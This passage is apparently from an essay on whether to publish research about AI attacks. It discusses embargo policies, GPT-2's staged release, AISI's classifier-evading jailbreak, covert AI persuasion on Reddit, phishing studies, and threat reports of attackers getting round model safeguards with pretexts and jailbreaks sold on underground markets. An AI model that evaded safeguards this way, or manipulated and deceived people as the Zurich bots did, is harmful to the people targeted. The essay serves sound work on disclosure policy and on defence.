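The argument for withholding a technique because few people could find it unaided is strongest when finding it took specialists months. Security researchers answer that attackers share what they know, so one discovery can soon reach many of them. The evidence is mixed. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks using secret flaws usually reached few computers before the flaws were disclosed, which suggests that attackers often keep valuable flaws to themselves. But the Linux maintainers now see several people find the same bug with AI tools on the same day. A researcher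 who found an attack with a widely available model should assume that others can do the same. Someone who needed rare expertise has more reason to expect that withholding the attack will keep it secret, at least until the next generation of models.

### Secrecy by default

A researcher can publish a withheld attack later but cannot undo publication. Two AI safety organisations have based rules on this difference.

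MIRI (2018), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, decided that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI argued that it is hard to predict what other ideas an insight will lead to, so a safety insight might later help someone build a more powerful and dangerous system. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to judge how dangerous an idea was before mentioning it to a colleague. MIRI accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders, which it considered a real drawback.

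*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, is more detailed. It labelled each project secret, private or public. Each secret project had a written list of everyone who knew about it, and one coordinator knew about all the secret projects. The policy also explained why the company couldn't trust all its staff with everything. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. Information that had already become public could not be made secret again.

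Both policies were written for ideas that could speed up AI development, not for attack techniques. Withholding an attack leaves people relying on a broken product, which withholding a faster way to train models does not. Secrecy by default is therefore harder to justify for attacks, although a written list of who knows the details would be useful in any embargo.

Security researchers also object that nobody can check an unpublished claim. A laboratory that announces a devastating attack but won't describe it may be mistaken, or may be exaggerating to attract money or influence policy. A defence that outsiders haven't tested may be just as unreliable.

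### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often know about the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this can lead to too much publication even if every one of them is careful and well-meaning.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If each person has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

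Suppose researchers' errors in estimating the value of publishing an attack follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each researcher then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. Because any one of them can publish, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the attack becomes public. If four researchers have the finding, there is about a 50% chance that at least one publishes it, and with ten the chance is 82%.

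Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The holders can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk to each other, each can require a higher estimated benefit before acting, and should require more when more people could act. They can also agree to follow a majority vote even when some disagree with the result. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, so that scientists could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

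The same problem can block useful publications when everybody has to agree, because the most pessimistic person decides. Suppose a jailbreak affects five companies, publishing a warning would have a true value of +1, and each company can veto it. With the same random errors, the chance that at least one company wrongly blocks the warning is 58%, before considering that companies dislike bad publicity. Conjecture's policy carried a similar risk, because every member of a private project had to agree before it could become public. So a researcher should seek other people's judgement without giving each of them a veto.

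As an objection to their own proposal, Bostrom and colleagues note that many people who acted alone, against the wishes of their peers, seem to have done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a discussion forum, emphasizes their concession about people like Ellsberg.

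The early supporters of full disclosure were unilateralists too, and their pressure seems to have improved software. This is consistent with the model, which doesn't determine whether a particular publication is harmful. If publication would do good, it helps that many people are able to publish. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to ask knowledgeable people before publishing, but it gives little reason to assume that they would say no.

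### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 tested several of these arguments. In February the company released only a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to study the risks of smaller models before it released larger ones.

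According to CSET, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision. Many machine-learning researchers thought the company was seeking attention and complained that they couldn't check its results.

Two master's students at Brown replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students had no experience building language models, but they could adapt the public code for Grover, a fake-news generator. OpenAI achieved less by withholding its model because another team had published a similar method. Gokaslan and colleagues released their copy, arguing that many others could make one and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

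Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, also replicated the model and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI. Leahy decided to keep it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, which is the kind of discussion Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But the Brown team released its copy anyway, so Leahy's decision can't have kept such a model from the public for long.

OpenAI's partners used the nine months to study possible misuse. One group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Another surveyed people, who rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. On this measure, most of the increase came with the 774-million version, which was already public in August.

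When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could reproduce such models themselves. It also released a detector that recognised about 95% of that model's text, but warned that attackers could use the detector to learn how to evade it.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this. The feared flood of fake text may have been unlikely from the start, or the delay may have helped, and OpenAI had no comparison that could show which. But the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the largest one and had been public for about three months when the largest was released, and OpenAI still knew of no serious misuse. That suggests the last stage of the delay prevented little harm.

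Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as a precedent. MIT Technology Review quoted him as saying that the AI community would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Five years later, Clark reflected on how hard it is to time such a decision, even for someone who correctly predicts what will eventually happen. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a comparable model for around $20. Secrecy might still have stopped a lone spammer when copying the model cost $50,000, but it stops nobody at $20. An organisation that withholds something because it is expensive to copy should therefore check the price regularly.

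### A partial release by the UK AI Security Institute

In February 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a new kind of attack on safeguards but withheld much of what a reader would need to use it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a program that finds text that, when added to a harmful request, stops a safeguard classifier from blocking the request. In tests in November 2025, the program worked against the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI used to prevent biological misuse. People had spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's classifiers and found only one universal jailbreak.

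AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, which is close to CERT/CC's usual 45 days. Both reproduced the attack with AISI's help and began working on defences. The paper explains the main idea, outlines the algorithm and reports how well it worked. It leaves out the code, the text that defeated the companies' classifiers, some human-written prompts and several improvements that made the method faster or more reliable. It includes one sample of attack text, from a test on a simple classifier the researchers set up themselves.

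Researchers who withhold details usually just assert that the rest is safe to publish. Davies and colleagues tested this claim by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from their paper. They concluded that an attacker would still need to do substantial research and development.

This was a good idea, and more researchers should copy it. But the paper doesn't give the number of engineers, how long they worked, how far they got or whether they used AI coding tools. Ten engineers failing after a month would be much stronger evidence than one failing after an afternoon. The result will also go out of date as coding agents improve, but AISI could repeat the test with little effort by giving the paper to each new generation of agents.

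One of the three reasons Davies and colleagues gave for publishing was that the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch can remove the weakness, and people who use classifiers for other purposes should also know about it. This is a strong reason to publish a warning, because AISI had told only the two companies whose systems it tested. It is a weaker reason to explain how the attack works, because without a patch the explanation stays useful to attackers.

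They also argued that the main idea is natural enough for sophisticated attackers to be exploring something similar already. This is plausible, since researchers had published a related attack on image classifiers by 2018. It is also consistent with the engineers' difficulties, because an idea can be easy to think of and hard to put into practice. In that case, the paper adds little to what the best attackers know and doesn't give the weakest enough to carry out the attack. It most helps people who could do months of engineering but would not have had the idea. Davies and colleagues don't estimate how many such people there are.

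The best reason was that the work points to a better defence, in which a company looks for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. The attack cost only a few hundred dollars per system, but it sent hundreds of thousands of requests and set off many warnings. The researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and an ordinary account would probably have been closed.

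A company can adopt this defence without knowing how the attack works, but it needs some evidence that checking single requests is not enough. The published success rates provide that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI also confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against their classifiers. Their confirmation answers much of the objection that outsiders can't check a partial release, because neither company had reason to exaggerate its own classifiers' failure.

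The case for better monitoring would therefore have justified publishing the results and advice without the algorithm. The decision to outline the algorithm depends more on the claim that capable attackers would soon have the idea anyway. AISI's choice was still reasonable, because the engineers had trouble rebuilding the attack and a company could easily notice it. A smaller company that doesn't monitor its accounts is more exposed. It also can't easily use the paper to test its own classifier, because the missing details hinder defenders too.

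### Between a full paper and silence

A researcher can combine several of the options below, as AISI did with a private briefing, a delay and a reduced paper:

| Option | What it costs defenders | What it denies attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper with code | Time to prepare before attackers can read it | Nothing |
| Delayed full release | Outsiders can't check the claim or protect themselves until the release | The details until the release, unless they find them independently |
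| High-level paper | Most readers can't repeat the attack or use it to test their own systems | A working method, but not the idea |
| Access for vetted people | Anyone the gatekeeper doesn't know or trust has to do without | Easy access, unless a recipient leaks the material |
| Private briefing | Users, small companies and outside researchers hear nothing | The method, the idea and the news that a weakness exists |
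| Silence | Even the people who could fix the weakness don't know about it | Everything except what they discover themselves |

A high-level paper works best when defenders can act on its conclusion alone. If they need the attack itself to find out whether they are vulnerable, the paper isn't enough, but the researcher can also give vetted defenders access to it or offer to run the test for them.

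Vetted access depends on someone deciding fairly who gets in. A gatekeeper who admits only well-known laboratories excludes many of the people who most need help. The material can also leak quickly. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

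Private briefings are a sensible first step, because the researcher can always release more later. But if the researcher sets no date for the next step, they can easily end up never publishing anything. They should decide at the start when to publish at least a warning, and who will verify the attack if the details stay private.

Complete silence is rarely the best choice, since someone trustworthy can usually reduce the danger if given the details. Keeping quiet makes more sense when nobody can act on a report and a warning would mainly help attackers find the weakness. Researchers who think they are in this position should ask a few knowledgeable people whether they have overlooked someone who could help.

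### Published and unpublished discoveries in cryptography

In 2026, AI-assisted discoveries about cryptography led to similar decisions about what to release. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents meant to resist quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. Outsiders could generate new keys and try the attack on them. The attack also weakened the larger versions, but they remained impractical to break. Publishing it helped the people evaluating HAWK and put almost nobody at risk, because no system in everyday use depended on the method.

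On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards for protecting data against quantum computers. It had shared them two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day.

The main result was a new attack that would run on a quantum computer. As the standards' keys get larger, security against this attack grows much more slowly than experts had believed. At current key sizes, however, the attack takes far more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack, and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards and to use the highest security level they could. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason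 to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) likewise reported no real-world risk to current security. Readers had the panel's sober assessment of the danger on the day they first heard of the attack.

That week, US officials were also responding to separate, still unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these discoveries led them to urge a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in calling for a fast switch.

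Treating the two cases differently makes sense because the published attack can't break anything people use today, while details of a weakness in current cryptography might help someone read private messages or forge signatures before the owners of millions of systems could replace those systems. Secrecy also hinders defenders less than usual here, because they already know the remedy and can start on it without understanding the attack.

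But organisations can't tell from the warning how urgent the switch is, or which of their systems to replace first. A hospital or a small bank may have to spend a lot of money on the word of officials and large companies. CIRG's members showed that outside experts can study sensitive results for two weeks before anyone publishes them. A similar panel could examine the secret discoveries and publish only which systems they affect, roughly how much work an attack would take and how soon to replace those systems.

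## Publishing research on how AI manipulates people

A finding about what persuades people may stay useful to an attacker for decades, because no one can replace or patch human judgement the way organisations replace weak cryptography.

The research can also do harm before publication. Someone who studies jailbreaks can attack a model from their own account, but someone who studies persuasion has to test it on other people. Telling those people exactly what is happening may change how they react, but withholding it deceives them.

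### The covert experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies without telling the forum's users or moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the model that the users had consented, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

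*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that replies tailored to the poster won a delta 18% of the time, untailored replies 17%, replies in the forum's usual style 9%, and ordinary human replies 3%. To tailor a reply, the team had a model guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. This profiling was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it made no clear difference to the success rate.

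The gap between AI and humans is less certain than it looks. The team replied to 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that stayed up, and people who found no reply convincing may have deleted their posts more often. The human figure also includes careless replies. But the tailored replies did better than 98% of the forum's most successful persuaders, so the AI probably had a real advantage.

The researchers said telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That is a reason not to warn each poster, but it doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interviewee compares the forum to a school, where a researcher would ask the administration first. The Linux experimenters at Minnesota had made the same mistake a few years earlier. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on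 a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and posted nothing. A test like that can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but it deceives nobody on the forum.

Ethical review did little to prevent the problem. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules and inform participants as much as possible. The university says the researchers alone were responsible because the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving in September 2024. The researchers' summary, however, says the committee approved the study.

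When the moderators learned of the experiment, they asked the university to block publication. The Decoder reports that they feared a published paper would encourage more experiments like it. The university replied that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The researchers first defended the work as socially important and later apologised. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish.

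Dropping the paper did very little to keep the technique secret. The researchers took their summary offline, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy, which includes the success rates and a diagram of the system. Defenders lost more, because no reviewer checked the results and the full paper never appeared. The moderators made a better argument for dropping it, which was that a researcher who can build a career on an experiment like this has a reason to run another, whether or not the results are dangerous.

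Reddit could still have helped other platforms by publishing what it knew about the accounts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit waited for volunteers to complain before banning the accounts if it could detect them during the study.

### Persuasion experiments with consent

Other researchers have measured AI persuasion on people who agreed to take part. The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants read a consent form saying they might talk to an AI, rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and received an explanation at the end.

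Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, much as in Zurich. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. But the extra facts were often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information.

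Hackenburg and colleagues published their code, their replication materials and the full text of all eight persuasion strategies they compared. Withholding the text would have protected little, since anyone could write an instruction like "use lots of facts". An attacker couldn't easily have known that this instruction works better than storytelling or appeals to moral values, but that was the study's main result, and the researchers could hardly have published the study without it.

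Their results also show that a large set of conversations scored for persuasiveness would be more dangerous to release than a collection of the most persuasive ones, because an attacker could do more with it. They trained a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among replies from a small open-weight model. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain.

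Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to get around developers' safeguards. In their experiment, however, the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o they had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI would have a chance to notice anyone who copied the method that way. By late 2026, an open-weight model could probably choose the replies instead.

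Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) withheld the conversations from the next large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI with elite debaters, professional fundraisers and others in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It also increased the amount people gave to charity from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence compared with a control group, while the fundraisers increased it by about seven pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

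The team released its data, analysis code and prompts, but only 24 of nearly 19,000 conversations. The UK's AISI, which funded the work, doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties. The conversations often contain personal data, and someone could use scored transcripts to train a more persuasive model. The 2025 results support the concern about training. Outsiders can rerun the statistics using the released measures that the team calculated from the transcripts, but they can't check those measures against the conversations. AISI could let an independent researcher check them on AISI's computers.

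Google DeepMind studied manipulation in a narrower sense, as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to change their views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Participants then decided whether to act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a small bonus.

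This study also deceived people. The charities, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told some participants that they were testing a new financial or health service. But an ethics committee supervised the work, the stakes were low, and at the end the researchers explained the deception in a video and in writing, then gave participants a compulsory quiz on the explanation. That is a much better way to handle deception than leaving people to read about it on a forum.

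When the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. But both versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less success, but may not have caused it. A developer that only counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss a model that persuades people by other means.

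Akbulut and colleagues published their protocols and materials, and aim to release the data, so others can test models the same way. A malicious developer could use the same test to select its most manipulative model, but would have to recruit and pay thousands of people. Honest developers need a shared test more than fraudsters do, so publishing the protocol was a good choice.

### Studies of AI-written phishing

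Researchers who study phishing have to decide whether to send the messages to real inboxes. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) chose not to. They asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that used up to four levels of detail about their jobs, and the participants knew the emails were simulated.

The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each extra level of detail, or roughly doubled over the three steps from least to most detail. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise found well-personalised emails less suspicious. A warning based on these results could be as short as "An email that correctly names your colleague and your project may still be a fraud."

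Francia and colleagues published the prompt that produced the emails, along with 12 altered examples. This probably gives attackers little help, because the prompt mainly supplies facts that any fraudster would think to include. Their design also avoided sending deceptive messages to real workplaces, though a survey whose participants know they are being studied can't show how many people would click during a normal workday.

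*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) does measure behaviour. Its researchers sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older people and deceived 12 of them, or 11%. The study also reports results by developer. Emails from Meta's models succeeded eight times out of 91, and those from all other models four times out of 177. Naming Meta pressures it to improve but also shows fraudsters which models to try first, the attention hazard Bostrom described. With so few successes, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The researchers could have told Meta privately and published the names after giving it time to respond.

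### Whether awareness protects people

Researchers often defend publication in this field by saying that people can resist a technique they know about. The best test of that idea comes from phishing training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). They randomly assigned the employees to different kinds of training or to none.

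Witts writes in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that training reduced phishing failures by only 1.7%. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports that employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were no less likely to be fooled. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least one malicious link, according to SC Media UK's *Research*.

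These employees already knew about phishing, so the trial shows only that another reminder adds little. A first warning about an unfamiliar scam, such as voice cloning, may still help people a lot, even if it is only one sentence long.

Psychologists have also tested **inoculation**, in which people see a weak or harmless example of a manipulation technique, with an explanation, before meeting the real thing. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false dilemmas (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six randomised studies with 6,464 participants, the videos helped people recognise these tactics. In a field test on YouTube with 22,632 people, recognition improved by about 5%.

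That is a modest gain, but videos are cheap and can reach millions of people. However, recognising a tactic in a test question is easier than resisting it in a conversation. The videos also teach people to notice crude tricks, while the chatbots in the political studies succeeded mainly by producing a lot of factual claims, which people are bad at judging. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt lied to. They also note that labelling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive.

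So awareness is a weak defence, and a detailed paper adds little to it. Training the hospital staff didn't require a list of the most effective phishing emails, and the inoculation videos explained tactics that were already old. This evidence can justify a public warning, but not the claim that releasing an optimised prompt will help the public protect itself.

### Defenders who can act for everyone

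A few organisations can protect people who never read the warning. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its email gateway blocks half of them. If the gateway missed one in a thousand bad emails, about 15,000 would still arrive each month, or roughly two for every three employees, but without it about 15 million would.

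Banks can stop a fraud even after the victim believes it, without knowing which words convinced them. One participant in the study of older people, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently come close to losing money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

These organisations need different things from a paper:

| Defender | What it can do | What it needs from the researcher |
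|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Test new models, refuse requests and close accounts that run scams | The prompts and test protocol, with the prompts sent privately |
| Social platforms and email providers | Find automated accounts and block messages | Timing, account behaviour and sample messages |
| Banks | Delay or refuse unusual payments | The steps a victim takes, and how long a delay has to last |
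| Telephone companies | Block suspicious calls or warn the person answering | Calling patterns, without the script |

None of them needs the most persuasive wording to be public. But they may not act on a private report, because the losses mostly fall on other people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse and making them liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Published success rates would help lawmakers decide whether these rules are worthwhile.

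Political persuasion is harder to defend against centrally than fraud, because there is no equivalent of a bank holding a payment for 24 hours. Few people would want a company to decide which arguments voters may hear. A platform can remove accounts that pretend to be someone else, as the Zurich accounts did, but an openly labelled chatbot that argues for a tax cut may break no rule.

### What secrecy and publication each cost

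Without published research, the public would have to rely on companies and campaigns that run their own tests and keep the results to themselves. Users of ChangeMyView never said they suspected that an AI had written the Zurich team's comments. Voters and lawmakers can't decide what to allow if they don't know that AI comments can go unnoticed in this way. Published results can also correct mistaken fears. The 2025 experiments found that tailoring messages to each voter, which many people had worried about most, mattered less than how the model was trained and instructed.

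However, a fraudster can use a recipe with measured effects the same day it is published, while a bank may need months to change its payment system and a school years to change what it teaches. How much an attacker gains from publication depends on whether they could have measured the effect themselves. Fraudsters can improve a script by trial and error, but someone running a covert political campaign can't see whether a stranger has changed their mind, so they can learn things from an experiment on 77,000 people that they would struggle to find out alone. Researchers should therefore be more careful about publishing political conversations scored for persuasion than most phishing emails, even though phishing emails look more dangerous.

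### A worked release decision

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot can talk people into a bad investment. It recruits 4,000 adults, who consent to a study of AI financial advice and know that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. Each person receives £10 and can put it into a fund that, unknown to them, doesn't exist. Afterwards the team explains the deception and pays everyone the full £10.

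The team divides participants at random into four groups of 1,000:

| Group | Share who invest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 20% |
| Chatbot with the team's persuasion strategy | 32% |
| The same strategy, after participants read a warning | 30% |
| The same strategy, with a day's wait before the money moves | 22% |

With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four points, so the warning may have done nothing, but the day's wait clearly helped. If the strategy worked equally well outside the study, a fraudster who used it on 10,000 people would gain about 1,200 extra victims.

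The team should publish the success rates, including the disappointing result for the warning. Banks need these rates to judge whether a delay is worth annoying their customers. The team can also describe the strategy in a sentence, for example that the chatbot first earns trust by giving good advice on small matters, which con artists have done for centuries.

The team should share the exact prompts privately with model developers, and with outside researchers who can show why they need them. It should withhold the scored conversations, for the same reasons as AISI. It can publish tables of numbers with identifying details removed, as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* does. If the team has trained its own model on the conversations, it should keep that model offline until an independent researcher has checked the results, and then delete it.

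The team could give banks and developers six weeks to prepare, then publish on a fixed date whether or not they have done anything.

The plan would change if the results or the topic were different. If the warning had cut the figure from 32% to 20%, the team should publish the warning with realistic examples, even though these would reveal a little of the technique. If a simple instruction anyone might write had worked as well as the team's strategy, withholding the prompts would be pointless. If the chatbot had argued about an election, no bank could step in, so openness about the results would matter more, but the scored conversations would also be more useful to an attacker.

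The team should write this plan and show it to the ethics board before it recruits anyone, because the consent form has to say who may later read the conversations. Before publishing, it should run a test like the one AISI used for its jailbreak paper. A few people who have read only the draft could write their own prompts with help from a current model, and the team could try the best one on new, consenting volunteers. About 200 people in each of two groups would usually be enough to tell a 20% success rate from 32%. If the new prompt does as well as the team's own, the team should either cut the description or accept that keeping its prompts private protects nobody.

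## Checking what published AI attacks have led to

After a paper is published, researchers can look at what attackers and defenders did, whereas a test with a few readers can only predict how much the paper will help attackers. In software, researchers have compared attacks on flaws that had public exploit code with attacks on flaws that didn't. No comparable study exists for AI attacks, so the evidence comes from developers' threat reports, studies of underground markets and interviews.

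Whether an abuse case counts against publication depends on where the attacker got the technique. The attacker may have taken it from an academic paper, copied a prompt or tool that a hobbyist posted, or invented it. Someone who runs an open-weight model with weak safeguards may not have needed a technique.

### What developers have seen attackers do

Google's threat intelligence group publishes regular accounts of how attackers use AI. The newest, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents. The previous edition, as summarised by the news site CyberInsider, describes a break-in where an attacker used AI agents to build and launch a campaign in under six hours that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The techniques were old, and the agents mainly made them faster. Google had not seen anyone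 use a fully automated system to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that they included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone trained another model on Claude's answers without permission. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have kept attackers away, but Fable 5 had also been public for less than three months.

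Google's edition of May 2026 says more about how attackers got past safeguards. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reports that state-linked hackers gave Gemini a false professional role to make their requests look legitimate, which it calls a simple method. Other attackers used material that somebody had published for defenders or researchers:

- Some experimented with a GitHub collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, packaged to help Anthropic's Claude find flaws in code.
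- A suspected China-linked group used Hexstrike and Strix, two publicly available AI tools for security testing, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform.
- APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits.

Some attackers have lied about who they were to get help from AI models, and they didn't need a paper to think of this. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers who posed as students or as entrants in a hacking competition. One China-linked group tried this after Gemini refused a request, got useful help, and began using the same pretext for other tasks. Anthropic reported the same month that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations while pretending to do authorised security testing.

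Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) is the earliest useful baseline. Google examined how government-backed groups used the Gemini website and found a handful of attempts to use public jailbreak prompts. The attackers pasted in a prompt and added a short request, such as one for malware, and Gemini refused. One group tried a second public prompt, was refused again and gave up.

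So attackers had public prompts by January 2025 but gained little from them. The later cases involve pretexts the attackers could have invented themselves and public tools that run many steps of an attack. This difference may reflect a change in attackers' habits, but it may also reflect which cases Google chose to describe, since its reports give no count of jailbreak attempts. Copied prompts are easy to recognise, however, so Google would have had a good chance of noticing if state groups had been using them successfully on a large scale.

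OpenAI similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster and were not gaining new kinds of attack from its models.

### Jailbreaks for sale

Hobbyists have published far more ready-made jailbreaks than academics have. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 131 groups of similar prompts. Most people posted only once or briefly, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. People also increasingly posted on websites that collect prompts, where newcomers can find them without joining a forum.

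That study shows how widely prompts circulated, but not how many readers used them to cause harm. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing harmful use in *Malla*, a study of 212 malicious AI services and projects, many of which they found in underground marketplaces. They identified eight language models behind these, along with 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of public AI services. Some sellers relied on such prompts, while others used models that had no real safeguards.

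Jailbroken commercial models were still on sale in early 2026. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, ran on them. Buyers don't need to know a jailbreak, because the seller maintains it. This extends the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe described, since one person who can adapt a published method may sell the result to hundreds who can't. Buyers' reliance on one seller also gives the model's developer a single set of accounts to close.

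Sellers of illicit access to AI services often need stolen or disposable accounts as much as they need jailbreaks. In February 2025, Microsoft described a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access. Buyers used that access to make fake intimate images of celebrities, among other things. Google's May 2026 report describes automated systems that open accounts in bulk and abuse free trials. Keeping a jailbreak secret doesn't reduce the supply of accounts, but better account checks would make even a public jailbreak harder to use at scale.

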